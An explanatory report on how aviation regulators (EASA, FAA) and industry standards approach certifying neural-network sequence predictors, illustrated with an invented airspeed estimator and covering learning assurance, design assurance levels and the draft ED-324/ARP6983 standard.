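# Assuring learned sequence predictors in aviation: what certification would require and what has not been shown

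## What learned sequence predictors are and how aviation equipment is approved

A learned sequence predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that estimates a present or future value from a series of recent measurements. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the function's outputs with recorded examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Researchers have tried learned sequence predictors on the remaining life of engine parts, the paths of aircraft and flight delays. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 articles on artificial intelligence in aerospace and classed 34% of the applications as predictive maintenance and 39% as flight management and operation.

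A regulator has to approve such a model before a passenger aircraft may depend on it. The approval system predates machine learning and was developed for parts that engineers design for a stated purpose and software that they write line by line. Most of the difficulties in approving learned models come from that history.

### The window and the output

To test a predictor, an engineer must first know exactly what goes in and what comes out. The input is the window, the stretch of past measurements that the model receives at once. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second. The output is the quantity that the model estimates, and the prediction horizon is how far beyond the last reading that estimate lies, which may be zero. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasting case as ŷ = f(x; θ), where x is the latest H readings, ŷ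 is the model's estimate of the next T values, and θ is the set of adjustable parameters in the function f. Training searches for the θ that brings ŷ as close as possible to the actual values that followed, usually measured by the average squared error.

An airspeed estimator for a twin-engined airliner will serve as an invented example. Airliners measure airspeed with probes that face into the oncoming air, and ice can block them. When the probes disagree, the crew have no sure way to tell which reading is right. The estimator does not use the probes. It receives the last 10 seconds of other data, sampled 10 times a second, consisting of six inertial channels (three accelerations and three rotation rates), the fan speeds of both engines, and the positions of the elevator, ailerons, rudder and flaps. These 12 channels over 100 time steps make a window of 1,200 numbers. The estimator outputs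 the current airspeed, so the horizon is zero. Every tenth of a second the window moves on by one step and the network computes a new estimate, making 36,000 estimates in a flight hour. Regulators assess the trained model and the data processing it needs, such as the scaling of its inputs, as one unit, called the learned component here and a "machine learning constituent" in their terms.

*Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) mentions earlier work similar to this example. A network computed synthetic airspeed readings from inertial data, elevator input and airflow angles. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for merging noisy measurements, then combined those readings with other data.

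A hundred rows sampled ten times a second span ten seconds only if none is missing. Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, point out that the standard versions of all the common network types assume a constant interval between readings, and that filling gaps by interpolation loses information and introduces bias. Some newer designs take the length of each gap as an extra input, but ordinary networks do not. If a data bus drops two rows and the software closes up the rest, an ordinary network processes the window as usual, even though the rows no longer have the spacing they had in training.

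### How the networks process a window

A convolutional network slides short filters along the window. With a filter three steps long, the result at each moment is a weighted sum of the latest three readings, zₜ = w₁xₜ₋₂ + w₂xₜ₋₁ + w₃xₜ. The weights are the same at every moment, so a filter that responds to a sudden pitch-up responds to it anywhere in the ten seconds. Further layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones. The receptive field is the span of readings that can influence the final output. Each layer of plain three-step filters widens it by only two steps, so the airspeed estimator would need 50 layers to cover its 100 rows. To reduce the number of layers, designers use dilation, which spaces out the readings that each filter combines. If the spacing doubles from layer to layer, six layers reach 127 rows. Wang and colleagues note that dilation widens the receptive field exponentially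 without adding parameters.

A recurrent network reads the rows one at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Pagliaro and Anzalone give the update as hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the new row, hₜ₋₁ the previous state, W, U and b the trained parameters and f a simple nonlinear function. After the hundredth row, a final calculation turns the state into an airspeed. The state has finite capacity and must hold everything useful from the ten seconds. Simple recurrent networks may also make good use of the last 5 steps but poor use of something that happened 50 steps ago, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with gates that control what the state keeps, drops and passes on. Luettig and colleagues found that LSTMs are commonly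 used to predict the remaining useful life of parts, which is the estimated operating time before a part needs repair or replacement.

Transformers compare all the rows in a window directly, without a sliding filter or a running state. For each row, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each row's query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A reading from nine seconds ago can therefore affect the result as directly as the latest one. For 100 rows, this takes 10,000 comparisons. The comparisons don't account for the order of the rows, so designers add a code for each row's position. Wang and colleagues observe that a single reading carries little information without its neighbours (20°C may belong to a warming or a cooling trend), which is why many recent versions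 first group the rows into short patches. Patches of ten would reduce the airspeed window to ten items and 100 comparisons. Transformers also tend to need a lot of training data, and flight data with blocked probes is scarce.

If engineers clear a recurrent network's hidden state before each window, its estimate depends only on the 1,200 numbers in that window, as with the other two types. If they let the state carry over, the estimate can also draw on information older than ten seconds, such as a slow change in the aircraft's weight. But it can then depend on anything else that has happened since power-up, so a tester who replays the same ten seconds may get two different airspeeds. The same is true of state-space models, a newer family that *FlowState* (2025) groups with recurrent networks because both carry a state and transformers do not.

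### Estimating, forecasting and commanding

Predictors with identical internals can do very different jobs. The airspeed estimator gives the current airspeed, so engineers can check its output against the true airspeed, recorded at the same moment on a test flight with working probes.

A forecast can be checked only later, and sometimes not at all. A mechanic who replaces a bearing because a model predicted it would fail will not learn when it would have failed. Predicting many steps ahead adds another difficulty, and Pagliaro and Anzalone describe three ways to do it. A model can predict one step, use that prediction as its next input and repeat, but errors build up. Engineers can train a separate model for each distance ahead, which avoids the build-up but ignores the links between successive future moments. Or one model can predict the whole future stretch at once, which is now the dominant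 approach in deep learning.

A predictor that controls the aircraft, for example by moving an elevator or setting thrust, has no single correct output, since several commands may be acceptable at any moment. Its outputs also affect its later inputs. If it pitches the aircraft up slightly too far, the next input window reflects that error, and a run of small errors can take the aircraft into conditions that no recorded flight includes. Good scores on recorded data are therefore weaker evidence for a controller than for an estimator. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since an airspeed estimate sent to an automatic throttle also affects thrust.

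### Models that stay fixed and models that keep learning

Developers fix a static model's parameters before use, whereas an adaptive model keeps changing its parameters in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes these as "learned" and "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Engineers can examine a static model before it flies, and if they retrain it on data from service, the new version goes through assurance again. They cannot qualify every version of an adaptive model, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a matter for research.

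AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and other members of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, lists practical objections to learning in flight: loss of configuration control (nobody knows exactly which version is flying), new behaviour that nobody has assessed, inconsistency that undermines pilot training, and "mis-learning". The group expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be static models only. It also described a milder use, in which machine learning helps engineers tune a conventional controller but plays no part in flight. Ordinary verification is enough in that case because the finished product is still a conventional controller.

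A recurrent network's hidden state does not make it adaptive. The state changes ten times a second while the weights stay put.

A static model is also deterministic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the same input always gives the same output, so a wrong output recurs whenever that input does. For a network with running memory, the input includes the stored state. Such an error is systematic, like a design mistake rather than a worn part. The only randomness is in which inputs the aircraft encounters.

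### Severity, probability and rigour

Approval starts with an item's effects on the aircraft, whatever technology it uses. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it caused by one or more failures, such as the crew unknowingly flying by a wrong airspeed. In the United States, the governing rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades failure conditions by severity and gives each grade a probability limit. Each grade also corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must build the item concerned.

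| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to work reliably, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
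| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities are averages over a fleet. Analysts estimate the chance that a failure condition arises during a typical flight and divide by the flight's length in hours, so a chance of 4 in 10 million on a four-hour flight is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the strictest figure starts from an allowance of one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, so each gets a hundredth of the allowance.

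The FAA introduced these numbers in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement. A calculation that meets them is evidence of compliance but may not be enough on its own. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. It counts multiple failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent of each other.

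Severity is graded by the effect of a failure, so one piece of equipment can have several grades. Luettig and colleagues assessed a system that identifies which lamps and other devices are connected to an aircraft computer. They found that mistaking a lamp's colour had no safety effect, but they graded mistaking another device for a lamp as catastrophic, because driving current through that device could start a fire. Pai's example is an emergency braking system that uses a network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis. Pai assesses only the alert to the crew, which backs up a pilot who is already looking out, and grades both a missing and a faulty alert as minor. The same detections could also trigger the brakes, which would need a separate assessment.

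The severity of an error by the airspeed estimator would also depend on how the estimate is used. A wrong estimate might be classified as major if it were displayed as an advisory figure, beside a warning that the probes disagree, and the crew were already flying by known pitch and thrust settings. If the estimate fed the automatic flight controls, a classification of hazardous or catastrophic would be more likely.

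Probability limits suit hardware because parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures come from mistakes that were there from the start, and nobody can run enough tests on a complex system to find them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance for software, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more of it where the consequences of failure are worse. Hardware has traditionally had to meet both of the table's right-hand columns, the probability and the DAL, and software only the DAL. The AVSI group describes the underlying assumption that if software is developed to the right level, the safety assessment can leave its design errors out of the probability calculations. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a probability target for learned components.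 How much testing it would take to show that a network meets such a target is a separate and harder question.

### What the standards govern

Four industry documents turn these principles into working practice.

*ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the current edition from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole. Developers use it to break aircraft functions down into requirements for systems and then for individual items, to check that those requirements are right, and to assign DALs. Regulators do not always recognize a new edition right away. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which the FAA lists as active, accepts the 2010 edition, ARP4754A.

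ARP4761A describes methods for assessing safety. Analysts list the failure conditions, grade them, and trace how component failures could combine to cause each one. One way to do this is with a fault tree, a diagram that links an unwanted event to its possible causes through "and" and "or" steps. The results go back into the ARP4754B process as safety requirements.

DO-178C covers airborne software, and DO-254 covers complex airborne electronic hardware. Both take the system-level requirements as given and address whether the software or hardware implements them correctly. The European equivalents are ED-12C for DO-178C, ED-80 for DO-254, and ED-79B and ED-135 for the system-level guidelines ARP4754B and ARP4761A. Ground equipment such as air traffic control systems has its own software standards, chiefly DO-278A (ED-109A in Europe) and the European ED-153. A path predictor on a controller's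 screen would fall under these ground standards, while an identical network in a cockpit would fall under DO-178C.

### Why a learned model fits badly

DO-178C depends heavily on traceability. Suppose the software is required to show a warning when two probes' readings differ by more than a set amount for more than five seconds. A reviewer can find the comparison and the timer in the code, and a test on each side of the limit. The reviewer can also work backwards from any line of code to the requirement it serves, and a line that serves no requirement is suspect.

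Now suppose the airspeed estimator has six convolutional layers with 32 filters each. It would contain about 17,000 weights, which is small by current standards. The requirement might be that the estimate stays within 10 knots of the true airspeed. No single weight implements that requirement, and no reviewer could say what a weight of 0.037 in the fourth layer is for, or whether 0.041 would be a mistake. The FAA's roadmap identifies the problem as the designer's inability to derive the detailed requirements from the higher-level ones, because the only detailed description of the behaviour is the network itself.

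Structural coverage fails in a different way. Developers following DO-178C run tests written from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Unexercised code means a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. The measure gets stricter as the DAL rises, from executing every statement at level C to also showing, at level A, that each condition in a decision independently affects its outcome. It works because conventional programs handle rare situations in separate branches, so a test suite that misses a situation leaves its branch unexecuted.

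A neural network's program hardly branches. It consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and every input passes through all of them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron (one of the small repeated calculations that make up the network) does some work on every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The one common branch, which replaces negative results with zero, doesn't help, because the same few lines of code serve thousands of neurons and one ordinary window of input will produce both positive and negative results among them. Testing the airspeed estimator on one second of level flight would therefore give nearly the same coverage score as testing it on a year of storms.

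For the technology of its day, the AVSI report rejects treating the training data as the requirement, even though the examples specify what the output should be. A data set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. A thousand recorded flights cover icing only if some of them flew through it, whereas a written requirement to stay within 10 knots applies in icing conditions even if nobody thought of them.

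The problem also affects the wider system. Designers protect against a failed computer by installing a second one with the same software, which is reasonable if the software is sound. But two copies of the airspeed network will compute the same wrong airspeed from the same window. Under the FAA's definition of a single failure, the pair offers no protection against that error. Failure analysis has a similar problem because it starts by listing the ways an item can go wrong, and the FAA concedes that a learned model's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

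The existing standards are still useful for learned models. Developers can use DO-178C to show that the code in the aircraft multiplies and adds correctly and uses the 17,000 weights they approved, and DO-254 to show the same for the chip. But they cannot use either standard to show that those weights give the right airspeed. European regulators have therefore proposed learning assurance, in which developers plan and provide evidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process.

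## What European and American regulators ask of a learned component

An applicant can give a regulator two kinds of evidence about a learned component. Development records describe how engineers made it, including which flights supplied the data, who checked the recordings and why the team chose one network over another. Measurements on the finished model show what it does, for instance the error in its airspeed estimates on flights not used in training. European and American regulators ask for both but disagree about which should count more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has organised its guidance around the development process, while the FAA wants requirements and evidence that concern the model as it will fly.

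EASA writes general guidance before it approves the first applications, while the FAA works out what evidence it needs product by product and expects general standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's main guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, a 283-page document dated March 2024. In the foreword, EASA calls the contents a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper has no legal force of its own, but EASA can apply its objectives to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how one applicant will deal with an issue that the ordinary rules do not cover. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification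 projects in a similar way, through special conditions.

Most of the paper's requirements for developers come under learning assurance. EASA's definition covers the results of the learning process as well as the process itself. There must be evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with enough generalisation (it does as well on unseen inputs as on the development data) and enough robustness (small disturbances of the input do not push the output past a stated limit).

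Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. On the left side, they break requirements down from the aircraft to the individual item. They build the item at the bottom, then test from the item back up to the aircraft on the right side. A learned component doesn't fit on one V because developers first train a model on a workstation and then build the software or chip that runs it in the aircraft. EASA therefore joins two Vs into a W. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing camera-based landing guidance, names the steps in the W.

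A manufacturer taking the airspeed estimator through the W-shaped process would start with a system-level requirement, such as giving the crew an estimate within 10 knots when the probes disagree. Engineers would then allocate requirements to the learned component and define its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions and input values they are designing it for. The ODD might be airspeeds from 120 to 350 knots with both engines running.

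The next step is data management. Engineers collect flights, clean the recordings and label each window with the true airspeed from working probes. They divide the flights into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models and a test set that they hold back. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite two objectives from the concept papers, DM-07 and DM-08, under which an applicant defines what counts as good data (complete, accurate, correctly labelled) and verifies the data against that definition. If the probes on every test aircraft read 5 knots high, the network would learn to estimate 5 knots high. Engineers would have to find the error by checking the data, because the test labels would contain the same error and the scores would not reveal it.

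In what EASA and Daedalean call learning process management, engineers choose the type of network, the measure of error and the training tools. They then train the model and verify the result, which completes the first V. Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 require suitable performance metrics and a check of the model against them on independent data that reflect real operations. LM-04 calls for a quantifiable generalisation bound, a statistical limit on how much worse the model may do on unseen inputs.

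The second V covers moving the model from the workstation to the flight computer. The flight computer has less memory and power, so engineers often store the weights with less precision. If the estimator's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the flight computer allows 256 values in that range, a weight of 0.037 becomes about 0.039. One change that small is harmless, but the errors across 17,000 weights can add up. LM-06 requires the applicant to document any such transformation and show that it hasn't degraded the model. Engineers then verify the model on the hardware that will run it, and a later change of hardware means working out which objectives to meet again.

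In the later stages of the process, people other than the original developers re-examine the data and the learning records. The team then verifies that the component and the system each meet their own requirements. By this stage, the records should allow an auditor to trace the exact weights in the aircraft back through the training run to the raw recordings. This replaces some of the line-by-line traceability that a neural network lacks, because an auditor can find out which data produced the weights, though still not what an individual weight is for.

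EASA requires applicants to identify the training environment, but not to prove that the training software is sound. LM-03 requires them to qualify the environment only if they want to rely on it as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model that will fly. On this point, EASA's position seems close to the FAA's, despite EASA's reputation for focusing on process.

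In its concept papers, EASA also asks for two levels of explainability. Engineers and auditors need enough technical insight to trace and justify the model's behaviour. Users need information they can act on at the time. For example, a pilot looking at an estimated airspeed might need to know how far to trust it, but would not need details of the model's internal layers. EASA accepts that full insight into a model's internal logic may not be possible, and expects additional safety measures where it isn't. It also wants systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

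Following all of this would not get every predictor approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will not initially accept any learned component that includes items at DAL A or B. EASA also limits applicants to offline supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer and training ends before the model enters service. The airspeed estimator could qualify as an advisory display whose errors are at worst major, but not if it fed the automatic flight controls and a wrong estimate would be hazardous. A developer also cannot claim a lower assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

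### Proposed European rules and the AI Act

EASA wrote the concept papers to prepare for binding rules, and the EU's AI Act now obliges it to produce some. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in every industry. Aircraft equipment already has its own approval system, so the Act applies to it indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law EASA works under, so that new aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. An avionics manufacturer will meet those requirements through EASA's rules, without needing a separate approval under the Act.

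The requirements are in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. Some have obvious counterparts in aviation. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, match EASA's ethics objectives with Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data governance, Article 13 on transparency and Article 14 on human oversight. Other requirements were less familiar to EASA. Its ethics objectives include the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise, which is a reasonable worry about pilots who stop cross-checking their airspeed because a computer does it for them.

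A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for an avionics manufacturer's duties depends instead on when the EU adopts the aviation rules, and work on those is at an early stage.

EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its summary describes new detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The specifications are general and do not yet apply to any particular kind of approval. A second proposal will connect them to the rules for individual fields. EASA's terms of reference for the task list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, air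 navigation services and aerodromes. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

The proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, with safety impact as a further criterion. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels:

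- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without dealing directly with a user or feeding a decision.
- Level 1 systems assist a person, who still decides.
- Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

A system that only displays an estimated airspeed would be Level 1, but one that uses the estimate to drive an automatic throttle would probably be Level 2. A higher AI level does not imply a more demanding DAL, since a Level 1 display can mislead a crew into a fatal mistake and a Level 2 system might only control the cabin temperature.

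NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it limits the criticality of AI systems at first and rules out learning during operation. Organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that their training, validation and test data represent it, and keep those data sets independent. New versions of a model would go through a controlled, documented change process.

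Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service, using measurable indicators. This would be unusually easy for the airspeed estimator. Whenever the probes agree, a computer can compare the estimate with them, so every ordinary flight hour yields 36,000 checks. But these checks would all come from flights with working probes, and the estimator is meant for flights where the probes fail.

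Pilots' representatives want a stricter standard of explainability than EASA, which asks only for information that suits the person receiving it. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, that would rule out most neural networks. A recorder can log every input and multiplication in the airspeed estimator, so its processing can be tracked, but being able to follow 17,000 weights doesn't mean understanding them. If the final rules moved towards the pilots' position, developers might have to give up some accuracy for a simpler model that a person can follow.

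EASA has extended its guidance beyond the scope of the NPA with Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. The new issue also covers Level 3, including operations with a remote or absent human user.

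It may also contain a more contentious proposal, a "net safety benefit" that would let a system that makes operations safer overall drop one assurance level, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes this proposal. If the post is accurate, the change would be substantial, because certification has traditionally been based on what happens when equipment fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. The argument for such a credit is strongest for something like the airspeed estimator, since crews without it may have no usable airspeed. The argument against is that applicants would have to estimate the benefit before the system had any record in service.

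### The draft joint standard

Rules of this kind usually rely on an industry standard for the detail engineers need, as software rules do on DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning will be ED-324/ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, has been working towards it since 2019. It would fit between the system-level guidelines and the software and hardware standards and leave those unchanged.

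According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard's first issue covers static models trained by supervised learning, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic systems. It does not cover cybersecurity or human factors. Developers still begin with the usual assessment of failure conditions. If that assessment results in a level above DAL C, or above the corresponding level for ground systems, they cannot use the standard.

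The draft allows a learned component to contain several items or to be part of one. The airspeed estimator would contain several items if its input scaling ran in ordinary software and its network ran on a separate chip. It would be part of one item if the scaling and the network were in a single program. Assessing the component as one unit matters in both cases, because an error in the scaling can ruin the output of a good network, and the two teams responsible might each test their own part and find nothing wrong.

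The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. By late October, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, described the document as a draft and gave a target of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027.

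The delay is awkward for EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's other conditions for recognising the standard are that it continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deal with learned components from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA has more basic reservations.

### What the FAA wants to know about the finished model

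The FAA began examining machine learning around 2021 or 2022, a few years after EASA, and held technical meetings with industry before it published its roadmap in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and leaves detailed rules for later. The FAA intends to use its existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, to begin with static models in less critical functions, and to draw on experience from lower-risk operations such as drones and cargo flights. It also intends to avoid treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and develop it.

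When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA uses an issue paper to record the problem and the method that the FAA and the applicant agree can be used to show that the product complies. The agreement applies only to that case.

At its technical meetings, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants are to write requirements based on each one and then show that the deployed system meets them. The table lists the characteristics as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, with invented figures for the airspeed estimator.

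| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the airspeed estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | An average error of 2 knots on the flights used in development |
| Behaviour | The output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the network outputs at 90 knots, when its ODD starts at 120 |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | An average error of 3 knots on new flights |
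| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | 95% confidence that the average error on new flights is below 4 knots |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | A shift of 0.4 knots when the elevator reading moves by 0.1 degrees |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs | Flights across the full range of weights, altitudes and flap settings |

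The gap between precision and expected error indicates how well a network generalises. A network that is off by 2 knots on its development flights and 3 knots on new ones has learned something general, whereas one that is off by 0.1 knots in development and 15 knots on new flights has mostly memorised its examples.

The wording on confidence could refer to the average error over many flights, as in the table, or to the uncertainty of each estimate, such as 230 knots give or take 6. A crew would find a range for each estimate far more useful, because it could widen when the estimate is less reliable. It is also harder to provide, since an ordinary network outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

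Data completeness is the most demanding of the six if applicants take it at face value. Dividing the range of each of the estimator's 12 channels into ten bands gives 10¹² possible combinations for a single row of readings. A million flight hours would supply 3.6 × 10¹⁰ rows, which would cover less than 4% of those combinations even if no two rows fell into the same one. A window has a hundred rows, and so has far more possible combinations. Most combinations cannot occur in flight, so the applicant would first have to establish which inputs are valid. However much data the applicant had, they would then have to argue that the network behaves sensibly in the gaps between recorded examples.

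Bezzecchi and colleagues give no pass thresholds for any of the six. The applicant must derive them from the safety assessment, and the FAA must judge whether they are strict enough. This suits a regulator that is still learning from individual cases, but it gives a manufacturer little idea, before it applies, of how good its model needs to be.

### Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level

The best-documented American case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed it using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is classified at DAL D. Collins and the FAA therefore chose it to work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting a flight at much risk. The account by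 Bezzecchi and colleagues has three authors, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.

Collins began with a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and ODD, the training data and how the company had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The paper also gave test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which they recorded in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the usual level of assurance even though it was only part of a larger software product.

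The case shows that a neural network can get through the FAA's existing process, but it is a limited precedent for other predictors because it was so well chosen. At DAL D the FAA asks for no probability calculation, so nobody had to show how often the network is wrong per flight hour. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D either, so the most obvious mismatch between neural networks and the software standard never came up.

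The network also replaces a known but slow algorithm, which engineers can presumably run to check its suggestions for as many inputs as they like. They have no such check for the airspeed estimator, whose true answers come only from flights with working probes, or for a bearing that a mechanic removed before it failed. The network may also not be a sequence predictor, because Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe it as working from a window of past measurements.

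An issue paper is an agreement on method, so the manufacturer still needs approval for the equipment itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agreement but no later approval of a product containing the network.

European forecasts of a first approval have been optimistic. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named a runway overrun alerting system as the likely first candidate, followed by a system that detects other traffic. The overrun system would be more relevant to this report, since such systems predict whether an aircraft can stop on the remaining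 runway. In a short conference paper in September 2026, however, EASA described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was exploring, and its list of recent milestones contained guidance, research and rule proposals but no approved product. The list may not have been complete, but it would probably have included a first approval.

### Process evidence against product evidence

The FAA objects that ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The concern is reasonable because training usually starts from random weights, so a team can train the airspeed estimator twice with the same data and procedure and get two different networks. The paperwork for both would be almost identical. In icing, one might stay within 10 knots of the true airspeed while the other's error grows to 20, and only testing the finished models would reveal the difference.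 Process evidence is safer for conventional software because reviewers can also read the code.

Some in industry agree with the FAA. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford on how Collins first approached the FAA: "We verify each feature by its behavior and its effect on system safety". On this view it makes no difference to the pilot whether a function is a neural network or ordinary code.

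The standard's drafters came close to a rebuttal when they presented the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025, though they have not published a formal one. SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft as performance-based because, they said, safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds with an acceptable error. System-level requirements guide the performance, the quality of the data and the process. The limit at DAL C and the exclusion of online learning contain the remaining risk from the technology's novelty.

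This answers part of the objection, because good records would not make a bad model compliant. The drafters are less convincing when they treat a deployed model, in the same slides, as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Suppose the airspeed estimator misses its 10-knot limit in one window in a million. At 36,000 estimates an hour, it would miss once every 28 hours on average. Calling the model correct would hide those misses, but a standard strict enough to call it incorrect would disqualify almost any learned model. The FAA's terms, expected error and level of confidence, describe it better.

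Product evidence also misses some errors. If the probes on every test aircraft read 5 knots high, a reviewer would find the error only by asking where the data came from and who had calibrated the probes, which are questions about process.

EASA and the FAA are closer in practice than their language suggests. Collins gave the FAA a full description of its training data and procedure, and EASA's objectives include performance metrics, generalisation and robustness. Neither route would accept a network on test results alone if a manufacturer bought it from a supplier who refused to disclose the training data. The manufacturer could not provide the trail back to the raw recordings that EASA requires. It could still measure expected error and sensitivity for the FAA, but not precision or data completeness, because both depend on the modelling data.

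The disagreement is still expensive because avionics are sold worldwide and manufacturers rely on regulators accepting each other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of duplicated certification could keep learned components out of aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and more use of the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU.

Another approach would let applicants choose their own process and argue directly for what it achieves. The Overarching Properties, which grew out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry in the 2010s, are three properties that an approvable product should have. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the users and the aircraft need. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined in foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has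 no unacceptable effect on safety. The applicant has to argue explicitly for each property, stating the premises and the evidence for them.

In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues used premise-based arguments to identify and reduce safety risks in a learned system that helps an aircraft align itself with a runway. They assessed safety at several levels to find failure conditions that come from the nature of machine learning. The report is research and does not commit the FAA to accept such an argument from an applicant.

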